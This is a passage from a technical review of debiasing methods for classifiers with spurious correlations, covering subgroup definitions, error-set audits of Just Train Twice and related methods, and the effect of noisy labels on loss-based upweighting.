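Splitting groups further made little difference. Most of this evidence comes from dividing the $(A,Y)$ and $(S,Y)$ groups into eight without using any new information, so the split couldn't have separated the bias-conflicting examples any better. CivilComments is a more realistic test because its annotations distinguish mentions of men from mentions of women, and Christianity from religion in general. These finer groups gave results similar to the coarse ones. *STaR-DRO* (2026) also found only small differences between coarse and fine groupings for a Llama language model fine-tuned to mark passages of text with codes and sub-codes.

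Finer groups are a reasonable choice when a team doesn't know which attribute matters, but they can be very small. The rarest combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$ each make up 1.25% of the training data, which for CheXpert is at most 40 X-rays.

Noise in the $(A,Y)$ annotations lowered AUC once it affected more than 10% of them, although group DRO and resampling generally stayed ahead of ERM. These results look more reassuring than those on flipped labels in the theory of random group errors, but the noise was milder. The researchers replaced a share of the annotations with random draws that followed the original group sizes. Small groups therefore stayed small, and even when half of all annotations were redrawn, 53% of the examples assigned to a small group still belonged there.

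After balancing with these half-random annotations, each of the two bias-conflicting combinations makes up 15.6% of the data, compared with 25% with perfect annotations and 6.25% without balancing. In the earlier model, flipping about 8% of the labels of $A$ has the same effect. The "50% noise" in this experiment is therefore much milder than it sounds, and an annotator who often confuses the two values of $A$ could do more harm.

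### Measuring how close reweighting can get

To measure how close the best weighting of the groups comes to unbiased data, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $U$ is the unbiased distribution, with a share of 1/8 for each combination of $Y$, $S$ and $A$, and $P_w(j)$ is the share of combination $j$ after weighting the groups by $w$, the predictor is

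$$\min_w\ \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_w)=\min_w\ \frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{P_w(j)}$$

Only four different shares appear in the data, each twice, because the two labels mirror each other. For this version of the divergence, the best weighting gives the groups equal weight in all three cases below.

| Share of each combination | Groups by $S$ | Groups by $(A,Y)$ | Groups by $(Y,S,A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
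| Strong half, $A$ matches $Y$ | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Strong half, $A$ doesn't match | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Weak half, $A$ matches $Y$ | 20.0% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Weak half, $A$ doesn't match | 5.0% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Divergence | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

For $S$, the shares are those of the original training data, and the divergence is

$$\frac14\left(\ln\frac{12.5}{23.75}+\ln\frac{12.5}{1.25}+\ln\frac{12.5}{20}+\ln\frac{12.5}{5}\right)=\frac{-0.642+2.303-0.470+0.916}{4}=0.527$$

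Most of this comes from the second term, for the combination that has only a tenth of the share it should have. The same calculation for $(A,Y)$ gives

$$\frac{-0.082+0.916+0.090-0.470}{4}=0.113$$

With $(Y,S,A)$, every combination is its own group, so equal weights reproduce the unbiased distribution exactly.

These results match the paper's numbers, but its formula has the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(P_w\,\|\,U)$. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the minimum in that direction is 0.332 for $S$, 0.094 for $(A,Y)$ and 0 for $(Y,S,A)$. The order of the three groupings stays the same, so the slip doesn't affect the argument.

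It doesn't affect the theoretical motivation either. The researchers start from the result that a model's error on unbiased data exceeds its error on the weighted data by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. A KL divergence in either direction bounds that distance. Computed directly, the distance here is 37.5 percentage points for $S$ and about 17 for $(A,Y)$. A model that uses only $A$ reaches the bound for $S$ exactly, since it is wrong on 12.5% of the training data and 50% of the unbiased data.

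The table also shows that reweighting by $(A,Y)$ groups leaves $A$ correlated with $Y$ within each half of the data. $A$ matches $Y$ in exactly 50% of the weighted data overall, but in 73% of the strong half and only 36% of the weak half. A model that followed $A$ in the strong half and did the opposite in the weak half would be right on 67% of the weighted data.

The paper instead claims that $(Y,S,A)$ does better because balancing the $(A,Y)$ groups creates an unwanted correlation between $S$ and $Y$. The shares it reports contradict this, because both labels remain equally common in each half. The remaining shortcut requires a model to combine $A$ with $S$, and networks seem to make little use of it. Accuracy on the worse $S$ group was only 1.3 points lower with $(A,Y)$ than with $(Y,S,A)$.

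### How well the distance predicts performance

Across datasets and both reweighting methods, the smallest achievable divergence correlated negatively with AUC, with a magnitude of 0.73 to 0.97, so a larger divergence went with worse performance. On CelebA, the correlation was −0.825 for group DRO and −0.930 for resampling. The researchers repeated the MNIST experiments with a weaker spurious correlation, in which $A$ matched $Y$ in 85% of one half and 70% of the other, and found correlations of −0.967 and −0.987. Results on a reduced MNIST dataset of 7,000 images were similar to those on the full dataset.

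However, the fifteen groupings provide less evidence than fifteen separate tests would. Six of them have a divergence of 0.527. For group DRO, another eight have values between 0.113 and 0.118, and the last has zero. Because the points fall mostly into two clusters, a strong correlation mainly confirms that groupings that capture $A$ and $Y$ together do better than those that don't. It doesn't show whether a grouping with a divergence of 0.2 would do better than one with 0.3.

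The predictor also understates the effect of noise on group DRO. Its value rises only from 0.113 with clean $(A,Y)$ annotations to 0.118 when half of them are random, yet performance clearly falls. The calculation assumes that group DRO finds the best possible weights, but the algorithm sets them based on the groups' losses, and the paper acknowledges that it may not reach the optimum. Resampling uses equal weights, so calculating its divergence doesn't require this assumption. That divergence rises to 0.189, which fits the drop in performance better.

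Calculating the divergence requires knowing the spurious attribute, how common each combination is in the training data, and what the test data will look like. The researchers knew all three because they had constructed the data. A team with a real-world dataset could use the calculation to compare groupings under a suspected bias, but not to find out which attribute is spurious.

### Groups used only to choose a model

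In an appendix, the researchers varied the validation groups used to choose the settings of Just Train Twice. The table gives the AUC of the selected models on the unbiased test set.

| Validation groups | MNIST | CheXpert | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, for comparison | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| None | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| $S$ | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
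| $A$ | 0.890 | 0.695 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| $(A,Y)$ | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| $(Y,S,A)$ | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.943 | 0.831 |

The results on CivilComments follow the pattern from the reweighting experiments. Just Train Twice does better than ERM when the validation set has $(A,Y)$ groups, but worse than ERM when it has $S$ groups or no groups. The results on the other datasets are less clear. On MNIST, every choice of validation groups beats ERM by a wide margin, and on CelebA the choice hardly matters.

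The X-ray results don't fit the divergence predictor, since $S$ does as well as $(A,Y)$ and $(Y,S,A)$ does worst. Unlike training groups, validation groups only select among models that already exist. Many scores are identical, which suggests that different groupings often selected the same models. The poor result for $(Y,S,A)$ may come from very small validation groups, where one or two X-rays can change which model looks best.

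### Other reasons why a group does badly

All these experiments concern one type of bias, a spurious correlation that disappears in the test data. They don't test whether the advice about disparities also holds when groups differ because the task is harder for some of them, annotators label them differently, or the training data contain too few examples from some groups.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, an overlapping team (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied the last of these explanations. They fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size while varying the share of a subgroup from 0 to 100%. On one collection of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On a collection of skin images, leaving out images from one source made the model almost 10% less accurate on that source.

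Neither a subgroup's rarity in the original training data nor the model's poor performance on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help. For instance, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but increasing their share in the fine-tuning data brought no improvement.

A better predictor was how differently the network represented the two subgroups before fine-tuning. Alloula and colleagues compared the network's features for examples with the same label but different subgroups. They proved that if the total variation distance between the two subgroups' feature distributions is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, then changing the subgroups' shares of the last layer's training data changes accuracy on either subgroup by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy.

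With two large radiology models, they used this measure to predict which attributes were worth balancing. Balancing by image type raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The effects were often modest, and the study doesn't give a way to find the best proportions. But it extends the warning about disparities to data where the attribute isn't a shortcut to the label.

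In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The predictions were less accurate for students eligible for free school meals or similar support, and reweighting by both group and label left this disparity essentially unchanged.

The size of the weights may explain why. In the test data, eligible students answered 52.9% of the questions correctly and other students 60.0%. Removing this weak correlation requires weights between about 0.88 and 1.11, which barely change the data. Dang and colleagues don't identify the cause of the disparity, but a strong correlation between eligibility and correct answers isn't a plausible one.

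When no annotation captures the cause, clustering might find better groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered the images using the model's predictions and features from a separate, non-medical vision-language model. The sentence clusters that failed in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, used no information from a model trained on the task.

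Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on annotations such as age, race and imaging view. The range is wider for the clusters partly because of how they were formed. The cluster with the lowest accuracy consists mostly of images that the model had marked as positive, so it contains many false positives.

Pacemakers were a distinguishing feature of another poorly performing cluster. When Bissoto and colleagues ran group DRO on the discovered groups, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so this gain could be due to chance.

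## Audits of the misclassified examples: which samples get the extra weight

The groups in the previous experiments came from annotations or clusters. Just Train Twice builds its group from the examples a first model misclassifies, and in 2021 Liu and colleagues checked which examples these were. Their four datasets include annotations of the spurious attribute. The method does not use these in training, but they show which subgroup each misclassified example came from.

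### What the error sets contain

The audit started with the worst group, the one on which ERM has the lowest test accuracy. *Recall* is the share of this group that is in the error set, and *precision* is the share of the error set that belongs to this group. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Size of error set, as share of training data |
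|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |

The first model misclassifies most of the worst group, but between 81% and 98% of the examples that get extra weight belong to other groups. This wouldn't be a problem if those groups were bias-conflicting too. To check, Liu and colleagues computed each group's *enrichment*, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. These figures and the group sizes are enough to reconstruct the Waterbirds error set. In the next table, the enrichments are published and the other columns are calculated from published figures.

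| Group | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the error set | Share of the group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 6.97 | 69 | 27% | 38% |
| Waterbird on water | 2.40 | 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 0.02 | 4 | 2% | 0.1% |

More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. The set also leaves out 122 of the 240 bias-conflicting images, and nearly all of those 122 are landbirds on water.

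Liu and colleagues suspect that waterbirds on water end up among the misclassified examples because waterbirds are rare, at 23% of the training images. This fits a theory from Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They prove that in the first training steps of a two-layer network, a background's pull towards a class grows in proportion to how many more images with that background belong to that class than to the other. In the Waterbirds training set, land appears behind 3,442 more landbirds than waterbirds, and water appears behind 873 more waterbirds than landbirds. If both backgrounds are equally prominent, the pull of land towards "landbird" grows about four times as fast as the pull of water towards "waterbird". The network therefore takes longer to classify waterbirds on water correctly, and it still gets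 some of them wrong when the first model stops training.

Class imbalance also explains why a simple formula is too optimistic here. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* assumes that the first model's prediction matches the spurious attribute except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, whatever the group. If a share $\rho$ of the data is bias-aligned, the bias-conflicting share of the errors is

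$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, bias-conflicting images would make up 72% of the misclassified set for Waterbirds, but they make up only 46% of the reconstructed set. The first model in Just Train Twice got about half of the bias-conflicting images right, and its error rate on bias-aligned images was 13% for one class and 0.1% for the other.

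### Why the second model still improves

Despite this mixture, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with true group labels. Applying the upweight factor of 100 to the reconstructed set shows why. The 136 waterbirds on water in the set count as 13,600 images and the 921 outside it count once each, for a weighted total of 14,521. The weighted totals for the other groups are 7,015 for landbirds on water, 4,907 for waterbirds on land and 3,894 for landbirds on land.

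| Training data | Waterbirds among images on water | Waterbirds among images on land | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 2% | 0.87 |
| Error set counted 100 times | 67% | 56% | 0.11 |
| The same, with waterbirds on water removed from the set | 13% | 56% | −0.45 |

The extra weight removes most of the correlation because landbirds on land, the largest group, are almost absent from the error set. On average, a waterbird on land now counts 88 times, a landbird on water 38 times, a waterbird on water 14 times and a landbird on land 1.1 times. The weights that balance a clean partition are 86, 26, 4.5 and 1.4, respectively, so upweighting the first model's errors gives the four groups the right order of weights even though most of the errors are bias-aligned.

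The last row corresponds to a test in which Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. According to the calculation, removing these images reverses the correlation, so water predicts landbirds. However, the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the bias-aligned images are necessary, because with a factor of about 33 instead of 100, the reduced set would make label and background independent, with 31% waterbirds on both backgrounds. Liu and colleagues raise a similar caveat about a related test, in which they kept the factor they had tuned for the full set.

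Another test replaced every member of the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was 86%, almost unchanged. So for this dataset, accuracy depends on how many images from each group are in the error set, and hardly at all on which images they are.

Class balance matters as well as the correlation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the bias-aligned members of the original set with random bias-aligned images, worst-group accuracy dropped significantly. Most of the replacements would have been landbirds on land. By the same calculation, the correlation would change little, from 0.11 to about 0.13, but the waterbirds' share of the total weight would fall from 64% to 30%.

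This helps explain why a perfect error set can do worse than an impure one. Liu and colleagues used the true annotations to give extra weight to all the bias-conflicting examples and only those, as a perfect error set would. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which used impure sets. On CelebA, most bias-conflicting examples are dark-haired women. Weighting the bias-conflicting examples by a factor of about 3.9 would make hair colour independent of gender, but it would also cut the share of blond people from 15% to 7.5%. In the experiments that compared group definitions, dividing the data into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples worked about as well as a clean partition, but both classes were equally common in those experiments.

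### The error sets of the other datasets

On CelebA, blond women make up about three quarters of the error set. They are bias-aligned and, as on Waterbirds, belong to the rare class. Upweighting the error set by the factor of 50 that Liu and colleagues chose for this dataset raises the share of blond people from 15% of the training data to about 72% of the total weight.

The effect on the correlation with gender is less clear. The published enrichments are 0.32 for dark-haired men and 0.01 for dark-haired women, although ERM makes more mistakes on the women. If these values are correct, the upweighting raises the correlation between blond hair and being a woman from 0.31 to 0.58. If they were swapped, which seems likely, the correlation falls to 0.23. Either way, much of the rise in worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1% probably comes from making blond hair more common.

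CivilComments is a more extreme case. Liu and colleagues grouped comments by toxicity and by which of eight identities they mention, and found an enrichment of about 8.5 in every toxic group and below 0.1 in every non-toxic group. Since the error set is about 11% of the data, the first model must have misclassified about 95% of the toxic comments in each group. It had learned little beyond calling comments non-toxic, so the second stage in effect gives more weight to the toxic class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, close to group DRO's 69.9%. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone also matches group DRO on this dataset.

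The MultiNLI set has the lowest precision for the worst group, 2.2%, but upweighting it does weaken the spurious correlation. Neutral pairs with negation have an enrichment of 2.2, while contradictions with negation, which follow the correlation, have an enrichment of 0.19. Given the group sizes and an upweight factor of 6, contradictions fall from 76% to about 53% of the pairs with negation and rise from 30% to about 36% of those without it. Worst-group accuracy rose by 4.7 points to 72.6%, about half the improvement that group DRO achieved. The low precision makes the set look worse than it is, because it counts only one group and doesn't reflect which examples are left out.

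### How precision limits the effect of a larger factor

A larger upweight factor can't fully make up for an impure error set. Suppose that $M$ of the $N$ training examples are bias-conflicting, and that $b$ of the $e$ examples in the error set are. With an upweight factor of $\lambda$, the bias-conflicting share of the total weight is

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{M+(\lambda-1)\,b}{N+(\lambda-1)\,e}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{b}{e}\quad\text{as }\lambda\to\infty$$

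As the upweighting factor grows, the share of the total training weight on bias-conflicting examples approaches the precision of the error set, which here counts all bias-conflicting examples. For the reconstructed Waterbirds set, this share is 5% without upweighting, 26% with a factor of 20 and 39% with a factor of 100, and it cannot exceed 46%.

Li, Liu and Hu observed a similar levelling off in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) with their method BAM, which upweights a somewhat different error set. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 80.1% with a factor of 20 and 88.8% with a factor of 70, and then stayed between 88.4% and 90.1% for every factor up to 180.

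If the weighted data are evenly split by both label and spurious attribute, the correlation equals $1-2S$. An error set with a precision of 20% then leaves a correlation of at least 0.6, however large the factor. This limit does not apply to the Waterbirds set because it is unevenly composed. At a factor of about 170, waterbirds would make up 67% of the images on both backgrounds. Larger factors would reverse the correlation, because 49 of the set's 53 land-background images show waterbirds.

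High precision is harder to reach when bias-conflicting examples are rarer. If a first model misclassifies 90% of the bias-conflicting examples and 5% of the others, the precision of the misclassified set is 49% when bias-conflicting examples are 5% of the data, but only 15% when they are 1%.

More recent methods also produce very mixed sets. In 2026, Kumar flagged 462 Waterbirds images whose predicted class changed when blurred. Of these, 169 were bias-conflicting, a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. Kumar then gave equal weight to four groups, the flagged and unflagged images of each class. This leaves a correlation of 0.56 between class and background, calculated from the published counts. No other weighting of the four groups would remove it, because 49% of the flagged waterbirds are on water but only 34% of the flagged landbirds are.

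Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true groups. Kumar concludes that wrongly flagging a bias-aligned image does much less harm than missing a bias-conflicting one. The result supports this, but it comes from a single run, and the weighting also raised waterbirds' share of the data from 23% to half. Kumar didn't test class balancing alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the flags.

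*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses classification mistakes to split each class into an easy and a hard branch, each with its own classifier. On CelebA, 73.3% of the blond men went to the hard branch for blond hair, and 74.2% of the blond women went to the easy branch. If these rates hold for the training set and the remaining blond women all went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the blond men there by almost six to one. The paper warns that class imbalance can have this effect, but its method still reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

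### When to stop the first model, and whether to update its errors

Which examples end up in the error set depends on how long the first model trains. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues trained the first model for between 20 and 100 epochs. The second model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when it had trained for less or more time because the error sets were less informative.

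Li and colleagues measured how training the first-stage model too long affects worst-group accuracy. In a version of their method that takes its error set from an ordinary first model, accuracy fell from 82.2% after 80 epochs of first-stage training to 75.2% after 100 and 68.9% after 120. The last figure is below the 72.6% they list for ERM.

BAM prevents this by giving the first model another way to fit difficult examples. Each training example $i$ gets its own trainable vector $b_i$, which is added to the network's output during the first stage:

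$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\kappa\,b_i,\;y_i\big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly the vectors affect the output. For a waterbird in a forest, its vector $b_i$ can supply the correct answer before the network learns to recognise the bird, which makes the network less likely to learn it. The network fits most waterbirds on lakes quickly, with little help from their vectors. Li and colleagues then discard the vectors and collect the examples that the network misclassifies. With $\kappa=70$, worst-group accuracy was between 88.5% and 88.8% after 80, 100 or 120 epochs.

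The benefit is much smaller when the stopping point is well chosen. The best result without the vectors was 87.1%, compared with 88.6% to 90.2% for the tested values of $\kappa$. BAM therefore helps mainly by making the stopping point less critical.

Updating the error set often while the second model trains can lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced the set with the second model's own errors at regular intervals. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 86.8% with updates every 30, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 77.1% with updates every 10. A likely reason is that the exceptions leave the set and lose their extra weight once the second model gets them right, so the model can go back to using the background.

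CVaR DRO, which always upweights the examples with the highest current loss, has the same weakness. On Waterbirds, its upweighted set at times contained as little as 20% of the waterbirds on land, whereas the fixed error set in Just Train Twice contains almost 90% of them. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the upweighted set than of the error set, but the upweighted set was so small that it contained only 13% of them. Worst-group accuracy for CVaR DRO was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, about 11 and 17 points below Just Train Twice.

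### Spurious features that the first model learns slowly

A good stopping point exists only if the network learns the spurious feature well before the features that define the class. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces SpuCoSun, a dataset built to test what happens when this gap shrinks. The task is to recognise four kinds of scene, such as residential or recreational, and the spurious attribute is a generated object in the picture. In the "fast" version, the object that goes with a scene is always of one type, such as a golf ball. In the "slow" version, it can be any of three types, such as a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn the object category. In both versions, 98.5% of the images in each class follow the correlation, and the network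 still learns the object sooner than the scene.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4 | 69.9 |

The slow feature does less damage to ERM than the fast one, but it widens the gap between Just Train Twice and balancing with the true groups from 1 point to 14. Joshi and colleagues explain that when the object is harder to learn, the first model relies partly on the scene early in training. It therefore classifies more of the bias-conflicting images correctly, and those images get no extra weight. Not every method that infers groups from an early model has this problem. EIIL, which looks for the split of the data on which the model's behaviour is least consistent, scored 64.4% on the fast version and 65.9% on the slow one.

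Core and spurious features can also develop together, so that no stopping point separates them. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. One part of each string determines the label through a core function, and another part determines a simpler, spurious function that usually agrees with the label. Both are "staircase" functions, which a network learns one term at a time, from simple to complex. The network learned the early terms of the core function while it was still learning the spurious one. They report that methods that rely on the spurious feature being learned first can fail completely in this setting. The data are artificial, but they argue that networks learn staircase functions in a similar way to real data.

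### First models that aren't biased enough

Even when the spurious feature is easy to learn, the first model learns something about the true class from training examples that break the correlation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured how much this matters for the biased network in Learning from Failure. These exceptions, called bias-conflicting examples, made up 1% of the training data in their datasets. They removed some examples from the biased network's training data but not from the second network's. The table gives the second network's accuracy in percent on test data without the correlation.

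| Bias-aligned examples kept | Bias-conflicting examples kept | Coloured digits | Faces | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8 | 75.9 | 63.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2 | 69.1 | 60.8 |

Removing four fifths of the bias-conflicting examples raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points, although these examples were less than 1% of the data. Without them, the biased network relied more fully on the spurious attribute, so its loss better separated bias-conflicting examples from bias-aligned ones. Removing bias-aligned examples had the opposite effect, because the network needs enough of them to learn the shortcut.

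Lee and colleagues knew which examples to remove in this test, but their method, BiasEnsemble, has to infer them. It briefly trains five networks from different starting points and keeps an example for training the biased network only if at least three of the five give its label a probability of at least 99%. Using several networks helps because each may learn a different part of the bias. On the face images, where gender is the spurious attribute, one network relied mainly on the lips and another on the hair.

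For the faces, BiasEnsemble removed about 76% of the bias-conflicting images and 8% of the bias-aligned ones. Since bias-aligned images are so much more common, only about 9% of the removed images were bias-conflicting. An error set with such low precision would give most of the extra weight to the wrong images, but BiasEnsemble only drops the removed images from the biased network's training data, which still contain 92% of the bias-aligned examples. Adding BiasEnsemble to Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 69.2% to 75.1% on the faces and from 71.7% to 81.5% on dogs and cats. Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached during training, so the absolute figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods.

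A first model can also rely too little on the spurious attribute if the correlation is weak. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 70% to 100% of the training images. Their method retrains the last layer on equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified images from each class. It chooses the correctly classified images with the lowest loss and the misclassified ones with the highest, on the theory that these most clearly follow or break the correlation.

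When the background matched in 90% of the images, choosing the misclassified images by loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 80.4% for choosing them at random. At 70%, choosing by loss gave 79.7%, lower than both choosing at random (84.7%) and ERM alone (84.4%). Ghaznavi and colleagues suggest that under a weak correlation, many errors have causes other than the background, so a high loss no longer indicates that an image breaks the correlation.

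## Experiments with wrong labels and poisoned data

The audits of error sets used data whose labels were mostly correct. An image can also end up in the error set because its label is wrong or because an attacker planted it to be hard for a model to classify. A method that upweights by loss gives these images the extra weight meant for exceptions to the spurious correlation.

### How wrong labels take over the error set

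In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, 1% are bias-conflicting and 10% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. If the first model uses only the background, its predictions differ from the labels of 90 correctly labelled bias-conflicting images and 990 mislabelled bias-aligned images. The other 10 wrong labels belong to bias-conflicting images and match the background, so the model fits them. The error set has 1,080 images, and 92% of them are mislabelled.

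Upweighting this set by a factor of 10 puts more than half of the total weight on examples with wrong labels. With a factor of 100, the share is 85%, and the second model mostly learns to give the wrong answer.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this. In their model, every input has $n$ independent binary features, each of which says something about the true label, and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. They fit a linear model with squared loss and look at the fraction $\theta$ of examples with the highest loss. The mislabelled share of these examples is at least

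$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{\eta}{\theta}\right)-\frac{C}{\sqrt n}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. With many features and 10% wrong labels, nearly all of the top tenth by loss is mislabelled, and so is at least half of the top fifth. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the wrong labels are at the very top.

Methods for training on noisy labels usually assume the opposite, that examples with a low loss are trustworthy. Learning from Failure uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss originally designed for noisy labels. The same property that protects a network from wrong labels also stops it from learning the exceptions to a spurious correlation.

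### Entropy in place of loss

Oh and colleagues propose to select examples by the model's uncertainty instead. For two classes, the *predictive entropy* is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to one of the classes. The formula doesn't contain the label. Suppose a waterbird on a lake has the label "landbird", and the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95. The loss is 3.0, but the entropy is only 0.20. For a correctly labeled waterbird in a forest to which the model gives a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. Selecting by loss picks the mislabelled image first, and selecting by entropy picks the exception.

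This works only if the model is unsure about the exception. If it gives the waterbird in the forest a probability of 0.05, the loss and the entropy are the same as for the mislabelled image, so neither measure can separate the two images.

A second theorem states that, with enough features, the highest-entropy examples are very likely to be among the examples of their true class that have the fewest typical features. The share of wrong labels among them is no higher than in the data as a whole. However, the theorem's "spurious cues" include every feature that predicts the label, the bird as well as the background. It therefore shows only that high-entropy examples are atypical of their class. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are also bias-conflicting, because that depends on what the network has learned.

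The method built on this idea, END (entropy-based debiasing), uses two models:

1. Train a first network with the loss $2(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the given label. This loss never exceeds 2, so a wrong label can't dominate training. A penalty on confident predictions keeps the network unsure about exceptions.
2. Add random noise to the training updates, save several versions of the network along the way, and average their predictions. This makes the uncertainty more reliable.
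3. Fit a gamma distribution to the entropies of the training examples and select those in its upper tail.
4. Add many copies of the selected examples to the training data and train a second network with ERM.

In 2022, Oh and colleagues compared END with other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA after randomly flipping some labels. One of these, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), uses a small set of images with group labels to predict the spurious attribute of the remaining images, then runs group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

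| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| SSA | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

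With 10% wrong labels, Just Train Twice already does worse than ERM on Waterbirds. With 20%, its average accuracy there is 13.5%, so reversing every prediction would give 86.5%. Such low accuracy would be expected if most of the weight is on wrong labels. On CelebA, the results at 20% have a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others did not.

Learning from Failure looks robust to wrong labels on Waterbirds because its weights helped little there even before wrong labels were added, when it was only two points better than ERM. On CelebA, where the weights helped a great deal, making 10% of the labels wrong reduced its worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 8.0%.

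END is the most stable method, but SSA does better on clean data and, on Waterbirds, also with 10% wrong labels. END also selects many examples from outside the two bias-conflicting groups. On Waterbirds with 30% wrong labels, those two groups made up at most 30% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

Most of END's advantage comes from replacing loss with entropy. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, a version of END without the special loss or the confidence penalty reached 71.6%, against 2.7% for Just Train Twice. Adding only the special loss lowered END's result to 57.0%, and adding only the penalty lowered it to 45.9%. Adding both raised it to 81.8%, so someone who adapts END to new data can't assume that each part helps on its own.

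### Cleaning the labels first

Removing mislabelled examples before looking for bias-conflicting ones can discard both, because algorithms for finding either kind select examples that are hard to learn. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) shows that this happens with several algorithms for finding wrong labels, and therefore reverses the order. Once the bias-conflicting examples have extra weight, the model fits them and their loss falls, so the examples that still have a high loss are more likely to be mislabelled.

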